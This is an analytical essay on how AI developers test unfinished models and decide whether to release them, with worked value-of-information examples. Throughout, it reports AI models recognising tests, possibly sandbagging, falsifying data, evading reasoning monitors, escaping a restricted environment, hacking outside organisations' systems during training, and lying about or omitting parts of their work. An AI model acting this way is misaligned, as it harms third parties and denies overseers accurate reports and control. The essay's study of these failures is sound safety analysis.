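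Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this kind of research in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and consider it unclear whether current methods can handle the most important failures that ordinary testing misses. No study appears to report how often an internal signal correctly predicts a dangerous ability in a frontier model, or how often it gives a false alarm.

A simpler signal is the probability a model gives to a correct worked solution. In the Pythia study, this probability forecast pass rates about as accurately as compute did. A developer can measure it directly at a checkpoint and so estimate a pass rate too low to observe in a few hundred attempts.

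Even a good signal would produce many false alarms if dangerous abilities rarely appear between two tests. Suppose that one does so 5% of the time, that the signal catches 90% of these cases, and that it also goes off in 10% of the cases where nothing happens. The chance that an alarm is right is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

Two out of three alarms would be false, so a developer shouldn't abandon a run because of a single alarm, but it could reasonably pause for a few days to run the full tests. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the chance that the model has a dangerous ability from 5% to 0.6%.

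### What developers disclose about unfinished versions

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, reports that accompany a model's release and mainly describe the released version. Anthropic's February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included unusual detail about earlier versions. Anthropic had tested six snapshots, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the final model. Some were better at biology and others at hacking or working autonomously, so the company based its assessment on the highest scores from any snapshot. It would have missed some of those scores if it had tested only the final model.

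Outside testers have also had early access for some time. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI also gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 to test for autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off the filter that normally blocks biological content, so the results reflect the model's knowledge better than tests of the public version would. The model scored higher than all the human experts on written tests of expert-level biology. Its results on longer tasks, where it had to act as an agent, were strong but less conclusive.

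In August 2026, OpenAI also reported a pre-release result, preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at that level, so the finding was useful well before the company had to decide about release.

These disclosures don't show how quickly a model improved during training. "Early checkpoint" could mean a model halfway through its RL run or one that was nearly ready to ship. To estimate the gain per doubling, outsiders would need several scores from one run, the share of the compute used at each point, and a description of the fine-tuning that staff applied before each test. Developers may worry that publishing this information would help competitors estimate their compute and methods, but they could give it to an assessor instead.

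### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

The most extensive access so far began in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord it signed later that month.

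Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on site. thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms for all four at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Model versions it can test | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones | OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
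| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | A sample of that run's checkpoints | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests cover problems such as deception | Selected public and unreleased models | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models, not defined further | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

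Apollo Research and METR can compare checkpoints from different points in training, which is an advance on testing only a release candidate. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in earlier joint work that models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. A tester with only the final model could find this problem, but couldn't easily tell when it began or which part of training caused it.

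All four assessments concern alignment and safeguards. None of them checks whether a checkpoint is far enough below a capability threshold for training to continue, so the developer still calculates the safety margin itself. thezvi also objects that none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

The assessors have much less access than an employee. thezvi notes that they can't use Slack and can speak only to certain staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors see and whom they meet. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes come largely from the assessors' own announcements and OpenAI's footnotes. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.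 One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

The assessors did get some rights. Apollo Research can publicly explain what it was unable to examine. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish one report on what training rewarded, and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model's attempts to undermine control.

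METR had asked for more access in October. It wanted evaluators of unreleased models to be able to use about the same code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. This matters a great deal for checkpoints, because a tester needs training code and computing power to fine-tune an unfinished model and see what a thief could get out of it. A tester who can only send questions to a checkpoint is limited to the version the developer prepared, with whatever elicitation gap remains.

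## Training first and withholding release if the tests are bad

A developer that doesn't trust its forecasts can train the model anyway, test it thoroughly, and release it only if the results are good enough. OpenAI's High threshold works this way, since the company needs safeguards in place before deployment but can finish training first. The approach protects the public only if three claims are true:

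- Tests of the finished model will show whether it is dangerous.
- The model can do little harm before release.
- The developer will hold back a model that it has already paid for.

Even perfect tests don't help if someone steals the model during testing, and a company with perfect security could still release the model despite bad results. Events at OpenAI between July and November 2026 tested all three claims.

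### What a passed test shows

A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore describe test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded on 5% of a set of tasks that required exploiting a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them with several attempts.

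Models and tests have changed a lot since then, but OpenAI still calls its own evaluations a lower bound in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Chance can also hide an ability that rarely works, as with the long tasks described earlier.

How much a clean result should reassure a developer depends on how often the test would have caught the ability. If staff thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance that the model had it, and the test detects it with probability c when it is there, then after a clean result the chance is

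0.3 × (1 − c) / (0.3 × (1 − c) + 0.7)

| Chance that the test detects the ability if the model has it | Chance that the model has the ability despite passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |

A developer learns a great deal from a pass on a good test, and almost nothing from a pass on a poor one. But developers don't know how good a test is for a new model. Whoever ran the first version of the GPT-4 Turbo test could not tell from the scores that a better version would find 14 times as much.

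Besides the elicitation gap, Barnett and Thiergart give two reasons why c could be low. Testers look only for dangers they have thought of, and a model that learned from very different data than people do may be dangerous in other ways. A model may also learn while it works, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a task might still learn the skills it lacks during a long attempt.

People who favour training first can reply that, to prevent misuse, a developer needs to find only what an attacker could get out of the model. Its testers have big advantages over an attacker, because they can use a version that doesn't refuse requests and fine-tune it on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that testers could match a government with specialists and a large budget. They also point out that testers lose their advantages if the attacker steals the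 model. The reply also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities its testers failed to draw out.

OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a result can depend heavily on how staff count refusals. One test has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. But Astra had refused many questions, and when staff counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, partly because of that adjusted score.

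For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a version that it had trained to help with requests the normal model refuses. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. On one, which asks a model to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein, its best score was 0.40 and the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI found that threshold difficult to set, and chose it after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests are stand-ins for a dangerous ability that nobody wants to test directly, so c also depends on how closely they resemble the real thing.

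### Models that recognise a test

The table above assumes the model tries its best. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (sandbagging). Testers can detect some of this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. At a slightly lower setting it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing time, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment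 in either direction.

Two other tests gave conflicting results. One, which OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden target nearby. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden target in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

AISI built the other test, which also involves difficult hacking tasks, in a simulated setting where internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. AISI counted differently in a later report. It found completed supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of Astra's runs and 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Eastern Eye's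 *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

Astra was much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test and much worse on AISI's, although both tested whether a model would break the rules when a hacking task got too hard. Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, found it discouraging that specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from high rates to almost zero, because this suggested that OpenAI had fixed particular symptoms without fixing the cause. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

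AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do outside the test. But AISI adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went ahead. This means a model that is careful only when it thinks the stakes are real can still do damage when it is mistaken.

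OpenAI's best answer is to test on real work. It took 54,218 tasks that staff had given to Codex, its coding tool, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. Astra got 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol got 73. To check the simulation's realism, OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still wrote about being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model did so, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

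This is much better evidence than an invented scenario, but staff can remove only the cases in which a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol and can do more without writing any, so Transformer suspects that Astra recognises tests more often than the measured rates show.

The evidence for deliberate underperformance is thinner. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, but staff had pushed it to evade monitoring. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like.

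The question came up again with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He thinks the model noticed the tests and held back. There are more ordinary explanations, since the two groups asked different questions and refusals alone had moved one of GPT-6 Astra's scores by 27 points. Still, OpenAI can't easily rule out that the model held back.

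Developers can counter sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on the task until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work where people already have examples of correct answers, such as known software flaws. It fails for abilities that go beyond what people know, because nobody has examples to train on.

### The cyber finding on GPT-6 Astra

Tests are most informative when the model succeeds, as Astra did in August 2026. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish given only a general goal.

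OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, and strengthened protection of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI also told the White House about its plans to delay the release.

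Because tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, it is sensible to take precautions when dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out. If OpenAI had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, it would have spent the following weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

Settling the question took 25 more days. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. Staff therefore built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws in one browser component, all of which had become public only between June and August. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it again found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September,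 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

None of the forecasting methods described earlier could have produced a finding this specific. The defenders of training first are right that measurements of a real model are much better evidence than forecasts. The tests also had a direct benefit, because OpenAI began reporting the two new browser flaws to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, but staff were already working with Astra when the first evidence appeared. Testing checkpoints earlier can shorten this delay but can't remove it.

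The finding also didn't stop the release. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after calling it Critical. Under its framework, bad test results call for stronger safeguards, and the company withholds the model only if it can't provide them. The decision to release then depends on how well the safeguards work, which requires different tests from those that measure the model's capabilities.

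OpenAI's main safeguard against misuse was to give different users different levels of access. At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking abilities. A programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Everyone else got a version that refuses requests for advanced hacking. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters can also block requests that the model doesn't refuse.

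The strongest argument for training first is probably that a developer can then restrict access, offering the model's abilities to people who fix software and trying to deny them to people who attack it. If the developer never builds the model, it can't give those abilities to defenders either. But in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its limits will also block some legitimate defensive work.

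The trade-off got harder with the next version. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits again and admits that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. In outside testing by the security firm Irregular, the new model solved none of the firm's 15 hardest challenges.

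### What a model can do before release

All the restrictions on users run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a thief who copies the weights and fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing.

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that determined governments could steal the weights of frontier models, and judged the developers' security far too weak to prevent it. OpenAI has since added encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, but much of this came only after tests suggested that the model might be Critical.

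The developer's staff are the first real users, and their work goes beyond anything in a test suite. In July 2026, OpenAI described a small example involving a model it had trained for long tasks. Staff had told the model to post the results of one experiment only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post and nobody was hurt, but other researchers had already seen the results, and a series of later record-setting competition entries built on them.

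OpenAI uses the same episode to defend limited internal use, because staff caught the behaviour while only a few people had access. Before restoring that access, the company replayed some internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. An internal model had also disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, so a model can be useful before its public release.

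Other incidents involved people with no connection to OpenAI. Most of the cases in this table come from Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which lists what OpenAI had disclosed by late September 2026.

| Who was on the receiving end | What OpenAI's agents did |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Broke into the company's systems during a hacking evaluation; more than 1,000 agents were involved in the incident |
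| Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system | Broke in |
| A community-run service that distributes Ruby software | Broke in |
| A German programming forum | Broke in |
| The US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Targeted one website of each |
| The US Department of Education | OpenAI was still investigating a possible incident involving a website |
| ChatGPT users | Posted images that users had supplied to photo-sharing sites, in more than 50 cases |
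| A public chatbot | Sent it queries from a training run that was meant to be offline |

These incidents contradict the claim that a model does little harm before release, at least for small harms. The organisations in the table hadn't signed up for OpenAI's products, and withholding the models from the public would not have protected them.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in the chatbot case, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI has since built the 35-second cut-off described earlier, which would have shortened the delay after the alert, though somebody still has to give the order.

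OpenAI also believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, customers were using a better-guarded system than the one under evaluation. OpenAI could have protected its evaluations better, and later did. But some of the difference is hard to avoid, because testers measuring how well a model can hack need a version that doesn't refuse, with real tools and difficult targets. AISI also tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, although it simulated every system the model could reach. Simulation makes a test safer, but it also makes it easier for the model to notice that nothing is real. A developer learns more from a test that closely resembles real hacking, but the model can also do more damage if it gets out.

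Defenders of training first can say that none of these incidents came close to the disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. The incidents also exposed the misbehaviour early, and OpenAI paused much of its training in response. Critics can answer that the damage stayed small partly because of what those agents could do and were inclined to do, so these incidents are weak evidence of how much harm a more capable model would do in the same position.

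The two sides also disagree about who should bear the risk. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI seems to assume that its RL has to happen and that it will try to limit incidents. Heelan thinks a company should be allowed to run RL only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is hard, it is the company's problem. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not unlimited damage, such as an agent wrecking the internet.

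### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The decision is the clearest evidence that a developer will hold back a model it has already trained.

GPT-6.1 Astra was dishonest about its own actions, went ahead without permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as more capable at complex tasks than its predecessor.

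Both faults may be side effects of OpenAI's effort to reduce what it calls laziness, where a model gives up on a hard task. GPT-6.1 Astra did give up less often, but a model that pushes through obstacles will also push through some that people put there on purpose. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that OpenAI's bar is especially high for models it releases to users.

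The decision had a real competitive downside. It came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, when thezvi thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead. A company that always put competition first would probably have shipped the model with a warning.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was still an easier decision than the one that worries people most, which is whether to withhold a model that customers would love but that could also help a terrorist. In that case, a company's commercial interests would conflict with safety. Astra's faults would have annoyed customers, who don't want an agent that lies about its work, and Altman described the decision as a normal business one because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

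In effect, OpenAI also gave up only one round of post-training, a much smaller loss than the pretraining run would have been. It kept the pretrained base for the further RL described earlier, and GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but its reports on its work more often left out obstacles it knew about. That is close to one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway and said it was investigating the cause. The omissions may well be milder than the earlier deception, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how much dishonesty OpenAI will tolerate.

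### The pressure to release

A developer has less reason to withhold a finished model than it had to cancel the same model before training. Suppose a company expects $5 billion in revenue from a model that costs $3 billion to train, and expects to lose $2.5 billion through lawsuits, fines and lost customers if it releases the model. Before training, the project has an expected loss of $0.5 billion, so the company should cancel it. After training, the $3 billion is spent whether or not the company releases the model, and release is worth $2.5 billion. Releasing the model is now the rational choice, even though the company's forecast hasn't changed. This calculation leaves out harm to third parties unless the company pays for it or chooses to count it.

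Restricting access by user softens this, because a company can earn money from a model without giving everyone all its abilities. But it also turns some dangerous abilities into products. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of its cyberdefense models as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The team that decides how much hacking ability to release therefore works for a company that is counting on selling it.

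Competition adds to the pressure. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI charged developers 20% less for the model than for GPT-6 Astra.

Companies have also relaxed promises under this kind of pressure. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. The same argument is at least as strong against withholding a finished model, since a rival may release something similar within months. The argument has some merit, but a company can make it whatever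 its tests find.

A company's promise to withhold a model could be more credible if the company said, before training, which results would stop a release. OpenAI partly does this for capabilities by setting thresholds, but it has been vaguer about alignment and monitoring. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki said that OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a certain level" and would hold back scaling if necessary. Transformer pointed out that he didn't specify the level. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, and OpenAI released the newer model to the public.

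## What is lost by deciding before the model exists

A developer deciding whether to train a model in order to test it has to compare the value of the tests with the cost of training the model. Engineers and economists worked out how to make that comparison decades before anyone trained a frontier model.

### The price of knowing in advance

Ronald Howard introduced information value theory in 1966. He imagined a company bidding for a contract and asked how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal its competitors' lowest bid. The answer, which is the value of the information, is the company's expected profit if it knows that bid minus its expected profit if it doesn't.

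*The Value of Information in War* illustrates the value of information with an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella costs $50 on average. If an umbrella costs $20, somebody who knows only these odds should buy one. With a perfect forecast, they would buy one only when heavy rain was coming and spend $2 on average, so the forecast is worth $18.

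A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. If umbrellas were free, everyone would take one whatever the weather, and a rain forecast would be worthless. Similarly, a developer has no reason to pay for a forecast of a model's capabilities if it would start the training run whatever the forecast showed.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and the unit could be a billion dollars.

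- The chance *q* that the planned model is dangerous is 10%.
- Releasing a safe model is worth 10.
- Releasing a dangerous model costs 200.
- Training costs 1.
- Having a dangerous model costs 20 on average even before release, because someone may steal it or it may do damage itself, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.
- Tests of the finished model catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones.

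Forgoing the run is worth 0. Training the model and releasing it without tests is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 − 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −14.

If the developer trains the model, tests it, and releases it only if it passes, it releases 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. That is worth

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 − 1 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.1.

Without tests, then, the developer should forgo the run. With tests it should train, and it gives up 3.1 on average if it declines.

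Training costs 1 and the average harm before release is 2, so the developer loses an average of 3 to get the chance to test. Once the model exists, the test is worth 6.1, because without it the developer would have to withhold the model and earn nothing. A model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, and release is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 4.8%. A model that fails has a 50% chance of being dangerous, so half of the models the developer withholds are safe.

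With a perfect forecast, the developer would train only safe models and release them all, which is worth 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1. That is 5.0 more than training and testing is worth.

| What a perfect forecast would avoid | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing dangerous models that pass the tests | 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 | 2.0 |
| Harm from dangerous models before release | 0.1 × 20 | 2.0 |
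| Withholding safe models that fail the tests | 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 | 0.9 |
| Paying to train dangerous models | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |

Most of the loss comes from the harm a dangerous model does, either before release or because the tests missed the danger, and the wasted training budget hardly matters by comparison.

To see how the answer depends on q, take the two kinds of model separately. A safe model brings in 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average, and a dangerous one costs 1 + 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 41. Training and testing is therefore worth

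8 × (1 − q) − 41 × q = 8 − 49q,

which falls to zero at a q of about 16%. Above that, the developer should forgo the run.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release without tests | Train, then test | Perfect forecast | What the forecast adds to the best other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| 5% | −2.5 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | −14.0 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 20% | −37.0 | −1.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
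| 30% | −60.0 | −6.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

A forecast's value peaks at 7.5, where the developer would otherwise be indifferent between training the model and not training it.

Real forecasts are far from perfect, and a weak one can be worth nothing. Suppose a forecast gives a warning for 15% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A warning then raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 14%, which is still below 16%, so the developer would train anyway. If the forecast instead gave a warning for 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the chance after a warning would be 40%, the developer would cancel, and the forecast would add 1.7.

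### What would reverse the decision

The result of 3.1 depends on every assumption in the list. Changing one at a time, and keeping q at 10%, forgoing becomes the better choice at these points:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Forgoing is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a dangerous model before release | 20 | above 51 |
| Share of dangerous models that the tests catch | 90% | below about 75% |
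| Share of safe models that the tests wrongly flag | 10% | above 44% |
| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | 200 | above 510 |
| Chance that the developer releases a model that failed | 0% | above 18% |

If the harm before release is 60 instead of 20, training and testing is worth −0.9 and the developer should not train the model. The tests are as accurate as before, but too much of the harm happens before they can prevent it. People may therefore disagree about whether to train first because they disagree about how well a company can guard a model, even if they agree about the quality of the tests.

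The 90% catch rate is probably too high. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. At a catch rate of 80%, training and testing is worth only 1.1.

The last row matters because the example treats the right to withhold the model as an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier work that counts a sequence of decisions as an option only if the decision maker has a credible right to choose later, a limit on what it can lose, and a later decision that matters. A company under commercial pressure to release has a weaker right to withhold than its policy suggests. If there is even a one-in-five chance that the company in the example would release a model that failed the tests, the public would be better off if the company never trained it.

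### A test halfway through

Suppose that the developer also tests a checkpoint halfway through the run. This test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Stopping at that point saves half of the training cost and reduces the harm from possessing a dangerous model from 20 to 10.

Assume for now that the two tests make independent mistakes. A safe model passes both 81% of the time. It brings in 8.1 and costs 0.95 to train on average, which leaves 7.15. A dangerous model has a 60% chance of costing 10.5 and a 40% chance of costing 41, which averages 22.7. Overall, the run is worth

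7.15 × (1 − q) − 22.7 × q,

or 4.2 when q is 10%. That is about 1.1 more than with final tests alone, and the developer can now justify the run up to a q of about 24%.

The checkpoint test stops some safe runs. If q is below about 4.4%, the losses from these false alarms outweigh the test's benefits, and the developer would do better to ignore the flags.

The weak assumption is that the two tests make independent errors. The same staff, using similar methods, will probably overlook the same things twice. In the worst case, the checkpoint test has also missed every dangerous model that the final test misses. If the false alarms remain independent, the value then falls to 3.0, slightly less than with no checkpoint test. The checkpoint test still stops some dangerous runs early, but the extra false alarms slightly outweigh that benefit. A developer that wants two chances to catch a problem should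 use different methods, or different people, for each test.

Information is also more useful the earlier it arrives. A forecast made before training with the same accuracy as the checkpoint test would bring the total to 4.8, because it would prevent the harm from possession entirely. A forecast that caught only 44% of dangerous models would match the checkpoint test's 4.2. So a developer can accept a considerably less accurate forecast if it comes before the run, but not one that is hardly better than guessing.

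### Waiting for better information

The analysis so far has assumed that the AI developer must train now or never, but it could also wait. Economists have studied the choice to wait since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of land when the development can't be undone and its benefits are uncertain. Preserving the land for now keeps both choices open, so people who expect to learn more should generally restrict development. The extra value that preservation has because of this expected learning is called quasi-option value.

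Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they don't dislike risk. This is called the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, reported strong support for it in experimental subjects' choices.

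Suppose waiting six months would give the developer the useful forecast described above, with warnings for 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Tests of other companies' models might provide this forecast. Suppose also that the wait lowers the value of a safe release from 10 to 9 because rivals make progress.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Train now, then test | 3.1 |
| Wait six months, then train and test whatever the forecast shows | 2.3 |
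| Wait six months, then train and test only if there is no warning | 4.1 |

A developer that treats waiting as the same run six months later will compare 2.3 with 3.1 and train now, which is the mistake Henry described. If it accounts for what it will learn in those six months, it will wait.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares two ways economists measure the gain. The quasi-option value is 4.1 − 2.3 = 1.8, the benefit of using the forecast once the developer has decided to wait. The option value is 4.1 − 3.1 = 1.0, the benefit of being able to wait at all. Dixit and Pindyck developed this second measure in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) for companies deciding when to invest. People who argue from "option value" should make clear which one they mean, because a positive quasi-option value justifies waiting only if it exceeds the cost of the delay, which is 0.8 here. The developer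 should not wait if the delay would take more than about 2.4 off the value of a safe release.

### When only the model can provide the information

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone builds. The chapter *Quasi-option value* in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis points out that a delay achieves nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. In the example, waiting six months without a forecast loses 0.8.

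The argument is even weaker if the developer can learn only by going ahead. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* studies this case, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example, and finds that the irreversibility effect can disappear. Training a model to find out whether it is dangerous is similar, because a developer who skips the training run keeps their options open but learns nothing about that model.

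*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. In practice, developers learn in both ways. Learning by doing risks an irreversible mistake, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The two can depend on each other, since a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been in use for some time. Much of what a developer learns by waiting also comes from other companies training new models. If every company waited, there would be no new models to test, and forecasts would improve much more slowly.

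The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have an advanced system to study, and then to slow down, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*. He therefore favours developing the capability quickly and pausing for weeks or months before deployment. In his model, long delays are best only if safety progress is moderately fast, and waiting gains little if it is very slow.

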